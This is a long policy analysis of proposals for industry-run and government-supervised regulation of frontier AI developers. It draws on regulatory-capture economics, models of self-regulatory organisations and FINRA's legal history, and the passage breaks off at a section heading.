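Suppose two companies each have a new model ready. If both spend a month on safety tests, neither loses customers to the other and the risk of an accident falls. If only one does, the other gains a month of sales. When those sales are worth more to a company than its own tests, each company does better by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Both then release early, although both would have preferred that they both test.

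Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the Hugging Face incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If a rule requires every company to do the same month of testing, careful companies don't fall behind by doing it. Amodei argued more generally that companies that coordinate to slow development can do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

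This is the best argument for common rules because it does not require any company to be generous. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, former officials accepted that there is "a real coordination problem" and that a body like FINRA, reporting to the SEC, could be a reasonable answer to it.

The argument depends on two conditions. Every serious competitor has to follow the rule, or the members will lose customers to those that don't. The members also have to be able to check on one another, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has the same reason to rush as before. Outside evaluators working inside each company could help with the checking. SAFA would have more trouble with the first condition, because Meta and many open-source developers probably wouldn't join at first. A law would apply to them whether or not they joined,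 and could also settle the legal doubts Amodei raised about coordination between rivals.

### Something now

The last argument for SAFA is that the alternative is probably no such body at all. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities, beyond the control of any government. Congress moved slowly on AI before the November elections, and the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing system for AI. If the danger arrives before a law does, a voluntary body that covers three of the leading developers is better than none. Fortune called Hassabis's plan "politically astute" because it required neither a licence nor taxpayers' money.

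In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules to follow. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A standards body with published tests would let a company know in advance what it had to show, but it could not prevent another such order without the government's agreement.

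This argument depends on the partial system leading to a fuller one, or at least not blocking it. Legislators who see a working standards body may decide that the problem can wait. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution without solving the underlying problem. Film ratings are also a warning, since no law has replaced them in almost sixty years. But Amodei's call for legislation in November shows that a company can found a private body without opposing a public one.

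### The defence from existing self-regulators

People who run self-regulators in other industries make several of the same arguments. BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs self-regulation for American advertising, says its system is quicker than a lawsuit and better informed about the trade. FINRA's leaders stress that brokerage firms, not taxpayers, pay for its work. Both organisations have an interest in defending the model, but also decades of experience with it.

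In the advertising system, rivals police each other. A company that thinks a competitor's advertisement is misleading can file a challenge, and the system's lawyers then ask the competitor for its evidence. This works well because every advertisement is public and a rival who loses sales has a reason to look closely. AI companies could do the same with models already on sale, but not with unreleased models, on which Hassabis wanted most of the testing done.

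Both organisations have some state backing. The advertising system can refer companies that ignore it to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and FINRA works under the SEC. Their records are therefore better evidence for the body that Hassabis first proposed than for SAFA as its planners described it in September.

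## The case that such a regulator serves its members

Critics of a company-run regulator expect it to serve its members out of self-interest, whereas supporters think self-interest will make it strict, since each company suffers when a rival causes an accident. The critics make three complaints, often together, but each concerns a different harm and needs different evidence.

| Complaint | Who loses | What would support it |
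|---|---|---|
| The rules are too weak | The public | Models pass the body's tests but fail tests by independent experts |
| The rules cost small rivals too much | Smaller companies and their customers | The rules burden outsiders far more than members and add little safety |
| The body delays legislation | The public, later on | Voters or legislators give up on a law because the body exists |

Evidence that a regulator is too hard on its members' rivals can count against the complaint that it is too weak. A test may be expensive for a small company because it is thorough, in which case it also protects the public. But a regulator could be both too hard on rivals and too weak if it demanded paperwork that large companies already produce and ignored dangerous practices that those companies would find costly to give up.

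### Small groups and large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few firms with a lot at stake usually organise better than millions of people with a little at stake each. If a weak safety rule saves each of three companies $100 million a year and costs each of 300 million people $2, the public loses twice as much as the companies gain. But each company will pay for lawyers and lobbyists, while hardly anyone will campaign over $2. People benefit from a successful campaign even if they don't take part, so most leave it to others, which economists call free riding. Three companies can avoid this more easily because each can see whether the other two are paying their share.

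Some of the dangers of AI are catastrophic, so the stakes may be much higher than $2 a person. Free riding is still a problem, because one letter to Congress barely changes the outcome, however much its writer has to lose.

### Rules that keep rivals out

According to ProMarket (2021), the Chicago economist George Stigler explained regulation using Olson's idea that compact groups of producers win such contests. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually seeks out the regulation it gets, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

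Stigler asked why an industry with political influence would seek rules instead of money. He answered that a subsidy attracts new firms, which share it until little is left for the firms that lobbied for it, while a rule that keeps new firms out protects the existing firms' gain. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter.

The US Civil Aeronautics Board had let no new major airline start up since 1938. The federal agency that insures bank deposits had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications for new licences a year, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while freight grew.

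Stigler also showed how a rule with an obvious public purpose can protect a particular industry. In the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which can damage roads. Texas and Louisiana set the limit at 14,000 pounds of cargo for a truck that served only one railway station, but at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway. A truck does no extra damage to a road by competing with a train, so road damage cannot explain the difference between the limits. The difference did match the railways' interests, which is much better evidence of exclusion than truckers' dislike of the rule. An AI standard could be checked the same way, by looking at whether its threshold for testing depends on how dangerous a model is or on whose model it is.

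Stigler's broader statistical results were mixed. As he expected, weight limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks threatened railways less. But limits were also looser where the roads were better, which suggests that the public interest counted too. A second analysis, of when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weak results that Stigler called "not robust". Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it made the idea famous.

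Stigler was writing about the state, which can force a company to close. SAFA, as planned in September, could not stop Cohere from selling a model. Its standards would exclude rivals only if large customers, insurers or a later law required companies to meet them, as the second stage of Hassabis's plan would.

In Stigler's examples, small firms did better under government regulation than they would have in the market because they had votes and sympathetic politicians. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Small firms lack this political influence over a private body, so three companies that found one have no similar reason to be generous to a fourth.

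A rule can also exclude companies even when it applies equally to all of them. Suppose every developer must pay $20 million to have a model tested. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million, which could easily turn a profit into a loss. If the smaller company gives up, the larger one may gain more than $20 million in new business, so it could profit from the rule even if the test did nothing for safety.

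But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, and a proper test may actually cost $20 million. The body could exempt weaker models, as Hassabis proposed, or charge in proportion to revenue. At 0.1 percent of revenue, the smaller company would pay $100,000, and the larger ones would have to cover the rest of its test. If the body could afford that discount and refused to give it, it would look much more as if it were protecting its members.

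Government rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The Food and Drug Administration makes companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. High costs for small companies are a reason to design safety rules carefully, whoever writes them, but they do little to show that a private regulator is worse than a public one.

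### Doing enough to avoid a law

Firms sometimes restrain themselves to avoid being regulated by law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) added this strategy to the economic theory of regulation. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if firms improve their behaviour enough on their own, consumers no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

Self-regulation that forestalls a law is not always bad for the public. For example, if a law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4, their net gain would be 6. Firms that voluntarily offer protection worth slightly more than 6 remove the reason to campaign. Consumers get less protection than the law would have given them, but they are slightly better off than if they had campaigned and won. The public gets less when it is hard to organise, because the more a campaign would cost, the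 less firms have to offer.

Maxwell and colleagues studied data on toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of how likely new regulation was. They found that firms actually released less pollution as the threat of regulation grew, though the firms may have done so to avoid a law.

Consumers lose if they stop campaigning because of a promise that the firms later break. Experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the American Political Science Review, suggest that this is a serious risk. When voters, activists and government officials were told about voluntary environmental programmes, even fairly modest ones, all three groups became less likely to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

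That last finding is awkward for supporters of SAFA. Members of a standards body can slow down without losing customers only if it includes every serious competitor, but such wide membership would also do most to persuade the public that no law is needed. With only three companies as members, SAFA would be worse at coordinating the industry but less likely to delay legislation.

There is little sign so far that SAFA has reassured anyone. On 22 September, a week after OpenAI confirmed the talks, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reported, and Bill Gates said around the same time that self-regulation was not enough. In July, after AI executives proposed a joint standards framework to G7 leaders, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, but involving governments and civil society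 and making the results enforceable. The charge of delay is hard to prove, because critics have to show that a law would otherwise have passed and that it would have been better than the private rules.

### How strict a members' body would be

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, worked out what an SRO would do if it cared only about its members' welfare. They modelled an SRO for financial firms, whose job is to stop its members from cheating customers. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, explained the model step by step and tested it in a laboratory:

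1. A client gives a broker money to invest. The investment does well or badly, but only the broker can see which.
2. The broker can report a bad result and keep the difference. If a good investment pays 200 and a bad one pays 20, the lie is worth 180.
3. The threat of an investigation and a fine can keep the broker honest. So can a success fee, if it is large enough to make the truth pay better than the lie.
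4. The SRO decides how often to investigate. When it investigates less, lying is safer, so clients have to offer a larger success fee.
5. The fees go to the SRO's members. The SRO therefore investigates less often than clients would like.

Nobody cheats in this model, because the fees are large enough to prevent it. Clients lose because they pay too much to keep brokers honest. Competition between brokers doesn't help them, since a broker who offered to work for a smaller fee would have a reason to lie, and clients know it. By controlling enforcement, the SRO lets its members charge more even though they compete with one another.

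Clients do have some protection, because they can take their money elsewhere. An earlier version, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), found that the SRO becomes stricter as its customers' alternatives improve. This connects the complaints about weak rules and excluded rivals. If an AI standards body drove outside developers from the market, its members' customers would have fewer alternatives, and the body would have less reason to be strict.

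DeMarzo and colleagues then added to their model a government that can also investigate. It cares about the clients, but its investigations cost more because it knows less about the trade. It sees what the SRO does and adds whatever investigation it thinks is missing. If the government would investigate 67 percent of bad reports on its own and the SRO investigates 32 percent, the government investigates the other 35 percent.

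Clients bear the cost of all investigations. The expensive government ones drive some clients away, which costs the members business. The SRO can avoid this by investigating 67 percent itself, after which the government has nothing to add. It has no reason to go further than that. Van Koten and Ortmann's main version of the game puts numbers on the result:

| Situation | Bad reports investigated | Payoff to members | Payoff to clients |
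|---|---|---|---|
| The SRO investigates and the government is no threat | 32% | 17 | 7 |
| The SRO investigates enough to keep the government out | 67% | 11 | 13 |
| The SRO does nothing and the government investigates | 67% | 8 | 6 |

The threat nearly doubles the clients' payoff, although the government never investigates anyone. But the SRO only has to be as strict as the government would be, and the government would be less strict if investigations cost it more. In versions of the game where investments succeed more often, the government would investigate 94 percent of bad reports if each investigation cost it 20, but only 85 percent if each cost 55. If the Commerce Department's testing center is as short of resources as some of SAFA's planners feared, a private body would not have to do much to match it.

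To test the model, Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play the SRO or the government over ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent of the pairs made the choices that game theory predicts, compared with the 11 percent expected from random choices in the basic game. The government players nearly always chose their best reply, but the SRO players found the game harder because they had to foresee that reply. Van Koten and Ortmann concluded that the results supported the model. However, the players were shown the payoffs, so the experiment shows that people respond to these incentives but not that real SROs face them.

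The good result also requires the government to know how strict the SRO really is. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) examines what happens if the SRO can announce one policy and carry out another. With the numbers above, an SRO that promises 67 percent and delivers 32 percent earns its members 17 instead of 11, as long as the government believes it. A sensible government won't believe it, so it investigates for itself. The SRO then has no reason to investigate at all, and both groups end up worse off, members with 8 and clients with 6. Van Koten's modest remedy is for the government to check that the SRO does what it announced and penalise it if it does not.

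All these results assume that the SRO serves its members, so they cannot show that SAFA's members would control it, or that three rival companies would agree on what was good for them. The model also leaves out people who are not customers, such as victims of AI misuse. Members lose nothing directly when these people are harmed, so they have even less reason to be strict, unless they face lawsuits, public anger or the threat of a law.

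### What a credible threat is worth

To see when that threat works, suppose that lax rules save a body's members 10, medium rules save them 6 and strict rules save them nothing. A new law would cost them 40. The members prefer the rules that save them the most after subtracting the law's expected cost, which is 40 times its chance of passing.

| Rules | Chance of a law, strong threat | Result for members | Chance of a law, weak threat | Result for members |
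|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 30% | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10% | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Medium | 5% | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2% | 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 |

The body picks medium rules under the strong threat and lax rules under the weak one. It never picks strict rules here, because they would leave members with a payoff of 0 at best.

Medium rules cost the members 4 more than lax ones, and the law would cost them 40. The body therefore tightens its rules only if doing so cuts the chance of a law by more than 10 percentage points. Tightening cuts that chance by 25 points under the strong threat, which is enough, but by only 8 under the weak one. The body's choice thus depends on how much its rules change the chance of a law. If a law were 90 percent likely whatever the body did, its members would do best to keep lax rules until it passed. A legislature that wants strict private rules has to make clear that it will pass a law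 if it doesn't get them and won't if it does.

The US government now also threatens AI companies for being too cautious. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an article for Tech Policy Press, recounts that President Trump threatened the frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an investigation into several of the companies, said that the country needed to win the AI race "absolutely". DeMarzo and colleagues assumed that the government wants more enforcement than the industry does. If officials would rather punish caution, a self-regulator that does just enough to avoid government intervention will be laxer than its members might have chosen.

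### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made the best-known attack on the companies' plans. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accused a handful of dominant companies of using fear to win an exemption from competition rules. He wrote that they wanted to set safety standards for the entire world and decide how fast the technology progressed, and he called the arrangement "a cartel by any other name". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar accusation in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), though he also called coordinating on safety "a very hard problem".

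Gomez supported the charge with two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. According to Gomez, the SEC approved three rating firms and never published criteria for how a fourth could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave their top rating to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The second precedent came from Europe, where car makers lobbied in 1985 for a broad exemption from competition law. They argued that modern cars were so complex and safety-critical that the makers had to control who sold and serviced them.

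The rating firms are a weaker precedent than Gomez suggests, because a public agency drew up the closed list and the firms were outside evaluators, not an industry's own regulator. The episode is still a useful warning for SAFA, which would set the qualifications for AI auditors. Published criteria that any competent firm could meet would avoid the barrier he describes, but would not ensure that the auditors were good. The car makers are a closer precedent, since they too gave safety as a reason to relax competition law.

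Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubted that AI companies could form a cartel like OPEC. She argued that technology executives compete too fiercely and that Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of one. This is a good answer to the fear that the companies will slow development to raise their prices. Oil exporters can raise prices only if they control enough of the supply, and if OpenAI slowed development, its customers could switch to Meta.

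If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic only slowed themselves down, Cohere would probably gain customers. Cohere has more to lose from a standard that its rivals wrote and its own models must meet, and the three companies could write one even while competing fiercely with one another. Competition law has its own criteria for telling a safety rule from an illegal agreement. Economic evidence of exclusion would have to come from the standards themselves, and SAFA has not published any. Gomez also has an interest, because Cohere sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries and would have to pay for any new tests.

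### Developers of open models

Developers of open models publish the model itself, so that anyone can download and change it. 李 reported that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to entry that shuts these developers in particular out of writing the standards. The concern is reasonable, because the founders mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers, and rules that suit this business may not suit others. A developer that controls access can watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model, but one that has published its model cannot get the copies back. A rule that required every developer to be able to withdraw its models would in effect ban open frontier models.

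The founders could reply that this difference is a real danger, not an excuse. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it matters a great deal whether anyone can recall it. A fair standard would state the required result, for example that a model must remain unable to give such help after users have modified it, and let developers choose how to achieve it. If open models failed this standard, they would be excluded for being dangerous. If they met it and SAFA still refused to approve them, the charge of exclusion would be much stronger.

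AI companies do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of open models. In July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised a letter supporting them, which Cohere and most of the biggest AI companies signed. Anthropic was the exception, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026). Signing a letter is easy, however, and this one does not bind anyone who later writes a testing standard.

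### The missing public

Austin objects that companies and officials are making these decisions in private, with no political accountability. She quotes Sam Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. She argues that most people would not accept that trade and that nobody elected Altman to make it for them. She thinks SAFA would not help because nothing like the SEC oversees it.

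In one poll she cites, 57 percent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63 percent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In another, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Olson and Stigler help to explain how majorities that large can fail to get a law. Polls measure what people prefer but not how much effort they will make, and Stigler thought politics tended to ignore the mild preferences of majorities. A member of Congress is more likely to lose an election by angering a large industry than by disappointing voters who care more about something else.

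One reply is that such polls give little guidance on the decisions a standards body makes, such as which test of biological knowledge a model must pass. Most voters have no view on that, and specialists would set the test under any system. But someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. Specialists have no particular authority on that question, and the companies have a financial interest in the answer. Public members on the board could give ordinary people a say in that decision without asking them to design the tests.

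Austin is almost as critical of officials as of the companies, which makes it harder to answer her by pointing to the government. At the end of September, the White House accord seemed to permit the companies to meet and set standards. The next morning, the FTC's chairman, who had attended the signing, revealed his agency's investigation. Trump then appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies. Austin thinks the administration can now approve the coordination it likes and threaten to prosecute the rest. An AI agency under the same officials would have legal powers that SAFA lacks, but it might well use them to speed up development.

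### Public agencies serve industries too

The airline board, deposit insurer and trucking regulator that Stigler used as examples of capture were all public agencies. Critics therefore cannot use his theory to show that a government regulator would be better than SAFA. He thought it useless to lecture regulators about their duty. In his view, the only way to get a different regulator was to change the political support it depended on and to stop rewarding its officials for serving the industry.

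A partly captured regulator, whether a public agency or a private body, can still prevent some accidents. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that the evidence of industry influence is overwhelming, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

An industry gains control of a public agency and a private regulator in different ways. A company that wants a lenient public agency has to win over politicians with votes, donations or jobs. Stigler noted that politics also slows decisions and gives powerful outsiders a say, such as the small towns that wanted their own television channels. Industries often overcome these obstacles, but doing so takes resources. The founders of a private body can control its budget, rules and choice of first board from the start. Hassabis's plan for an independent majority on the board would remove part of that advantage,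 but the September reports did not say whether SAFA's board would have such a majority.

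## The case for a government-supervised body, and the objections to it

Supervised self-regulation is meant to use the industry's knowledge and money without giving the industry final authority. Hassabis's July proposal was modeled on FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that the Treasury-backed plan the White House was reviewing that month was too.

### How FINRA answers to the SEC

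Individual brokers, as well as firms, must belong to FINRA. Its rules cover how brokers treat customers, how firms supervise their staff, what records they keep and how they guard against money laundering. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes two ways of changing these rules. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A full rewrite first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, a process that often takes a few months.

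FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or end its business for good. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The SEC can delete a FINRA rule or write a new one, and it can take a broker to court itself if FINRA fails to act. A broker can ask the SEC to cancel a FINRA penalty. The SEC also sets terms for FINRA's board, where public members currently outnumber industry ones. No outsider has comparable powers over CARA. Only the studios' and cinema owners' associations can change its rules, and a film-maker who loses before its appeals board can go only to private mediation and arbitration.

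The SEC did not always have this much control. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes an early SEC chairman, William O. Douglas, who wanted government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". For decades exchanges and dealers largely governed themselves. When that left gaps, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to review disciplinary decisions and rewrite rules. FINRA's recent record is therefore evidence about self-regulation under close supervision. An AI body with a distant supervisor would be more like the system that Congress tightened.

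### A design for AI

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, wrote the April Lawfare proposal for a supervised SRO for AI. He revised it in July, after the companies had published their own plans, and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) changed several of the main design choices.

| Question | April design | July design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Developers above a threshold that could combine computing power, revenue and research spending | Any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations |
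| Which agency supervises? | A new one | One built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, possibly still inside the Commerce Department |
| Who sits on the board? | One person from each member, plus independent directors | A majority of independent governors, plus industry governors whom the members elect |
| Who pays? | AI developers, through fees | Companies that supply computing power, which would pass on the cost |

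Only a handful of models on the market in July had exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold. The threshold measures the computation used in training, not how dangerous the model is, so Thomas wants a test of capability to replace it eventually. The supervisor would decide when to make the change, because members would have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves. SAFA's planners, by contrast, intend to set the thresholds themselves.

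The SRO's technical staff would draft rules with the help of engineers on loan from the companies. Thomas expects that an SRO under no pressure would write one set of rules that met its legal duties and then stop. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. This combines the power of the federal energy regulator, which can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard, with that of the SEC, which can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises.

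Thomas illustrates the testing process with a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological danger:

1. The developer runs a further set of safety tests and submits the results before release.
2. If the results are poor, the developer has to add safeguards or keep the model off the market.
3. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the developer.
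4. If the SRO does nothing, the supervisor can go to court to suspend the model.

The July version leaves most suspensions and large fines to the supervisor, while the SRO handles lighter penalties such as extra testing. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. Rules that applied only to models on sale would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The July version also lets the SRO's staff audit how developers choose data and train models.

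Foreign developers would have to meet the standards but would get no vote. Cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified it. For open models, the supervisor would keep a register of versions that had passed publicly funded tests. A business that used one would have to swear that it had not weakened the safeguards. Determined individuals could still download an unapproved model. Thomas accepts this gap because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

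### Thomas on capture

Thomas concedes that companies would try to capture the SRO but points out that they already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public cannot see. A formal process with public comment would improve on that. But a public agency would hold public consultations too, so this argument favors an SRO over the present system but not over an agency.

The July design has better protections. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and the supervisor could punish the SRO if it failed to enforce its rules. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants governors the industry respects, but this procedure lets the industry governors veto any independent candidate, and they might well do so to someone who had criticised their companies.

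Thomas also expects members to want enforcement, because each rule is harder for some developers to follow than for others, and those that can follow it easily will want their rivals to comply. This incentive should work for existing rules, but it helps less when members avoid writing a rule because it would burden all of them heavily.

Thomas argues that the cost of complying with the rules would not keep out a serious competitor, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars. That is probably right about the cost of tests, but it does not address the concern of open-model developers, who fear conditions they could not meet at any price, such as being able to recall every copy of a model. Under the July design, the supervisor would write the rules for open models, so companies that sell closed models would not control those rules.

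### Separating the standards from the money

In the CFR article, the former officials' first condition is that the new body's three functions be split up from the start, each with its own organisation and funds: defining what counts as safe, building the testing equipment, and carrying out the evaluations. No money from AI companies should influence the definition of safety. The companies could instead pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use, for example through MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

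Thomas separates the staff who design tests from those who enforce the rules, but both would work for one organisation with one budget. His charge on computing power would reduce any single developer's influence, since no developer could threaten to stop paying. Much of the money would still come indirectly from AI companies, so the charge would probably fail CFR's condition.

CFR also describes problems that brokerage regulation never posed. A body that sees every leading model before release would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. Companies currently grant testers access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Allied governments may not trust standards set by an American body that American companies fund. The science of testing is also unsettled. Models reach the maximum score on benchmarks,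 evaluators don't report how uncertain their results are, and a model can change after it has passed. Even a supervisor with strong legal powers would have to judge whether a test result was meaningful.

### Why not a public agency?

Some critics accept that an SRO could be useful but object to relying on it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, published by the progressive Roosevelt Institute, wrote that SROs could be one piece of AI regulation "but never the entire thing". He worries about a system that locks in a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, also published by the institute, objected to self-regulation more broadly and wanted democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*,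 called for oversight that makes AI companies act in the public interest.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) made the most recent proposal for a new expert agency, which they put to Congress on 2 December. Their case rests on problems that frontier testing does not cover. They compare current policy to software patched so often that each new feature takes more work to add than the last. AI developers depend on data brokers, cloud companies, search engines and app stores, and Congress never dealt with the problems in those markets. A body that only tested models for dangerous abilities would not address those problems.

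Thomas agrees that an SRO would not deal with job losses or copyright, so he and Steele disagree less than it first appears. Both could support an SRO limited to preventing catastrophes, within a wider system of public regulation. The harder question is whether a private body should have that job at all.

Thomas writes that Congress could in theory give an agency every advantage of an SRO, including industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures. But he puts the going rate for a top AI engineer at about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. US bank supervisors such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation already have some of these advantages, since they are funded by charges to banks and pay more than the standard federal scale, although not $1 million. An agency could also hire contractors for the most specialised work.

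His other reason is political. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency will tend to follow the party in power. A private board would be better protected if only the board could remove its members. That protection matters more under an administration that has threatened to prosecute companies for slowing AI development, but it also exposes the private body to its most serious legal challenge.

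### Can Congress give this power to a private body?

The Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to a private organisation, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. Courts ask whether a public official has the final say. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal communications fund that relied on a private administrator's advice, because the agency in charge kept the power to decide. A private body can advise, but its recommendations cannot take legal effect without the agency's approval (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

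FINRA can punish brokerage firms, and one of them, Alpine Securities of Utah, has spent years asking courts to rule FINRA unconstitutional. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to 2019, when FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In 2022 a FINRA panel barred the firm, ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and told it to stop these practices. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA concluded that the firm had broken the order to stop more than 35,000 times, and began a fast-track case to expel it.

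Alpine's lawyers argued that FINRA has too much government power if it is private. They also argued that if it is part of the government, its leaders hold office illegally because they were not appointed the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for senior officials. In *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024), the D.C. Circuit appeals court gave Alpine part of what it wanted, holding that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. According to Notice & Comment, a legal blog, the court singled out expulsion because an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later victory before the SEC cannot undo that. One judge would have gone further and stopped FINRA's enforcement work altogether.

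FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining eight claims. She ruled for FINRA on seven and found that the court had no jurisdiction over the other. She held that FINRA is a private organisation and that this arrangement is lawful because FINRA is subordinate to the SEC. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

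Other courts have raised doubts about the arrangement. In March, a judge in a case brought by the broker Frank Black wrote that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design", but dismissed his claim because the SEC had already finished with the case. This account comes from *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* by Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents Black. He is appealing. In June, a third court ruled against a brokerage firm owner who said FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the judges also questioned whether FINRA and the SEC can punish people without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

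Horse racing may matter more for AI, because Congress recently created a new private regulator for it. A 2020 law empowered a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, to make and enforce safety and doping rules for thoroughbred racing. On 11 June 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reissued an earlier ruling against part of the law and said the *Consumers' Research* decision had not changed its view (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The court accepted the authority's power to write rules but not its power to enforce them, according to *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional* (Thornton, 2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that appeals courts have split on the enforcement question.

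The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, wants to rule out the model entirely. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that people who examine companies and enforce federal law exercise the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them and Congress must have a role in appointing them. FINRA's staff meet neither condition. Judge Howell had already rejected this argument in April on the ground that FINRA is not part of the government, and Morgan's article does not discuss her ruling. Higher courts may still disagree with her.

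Thomas's design is fairly safe from legal challenge where the supervisor approves rules, hears appeals and can enforce the rules itself. The risk is greater where the SRO acts first and the supervisor reviews its decision later. Alpine's case depended on a penalty that no later review could undo, and the harm from delaying an AI release might also be irreversible. A developer that wins its appeal can recover a fine, but if the appeal takes a year, rivals may have released better models by then.

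### What supervision costs

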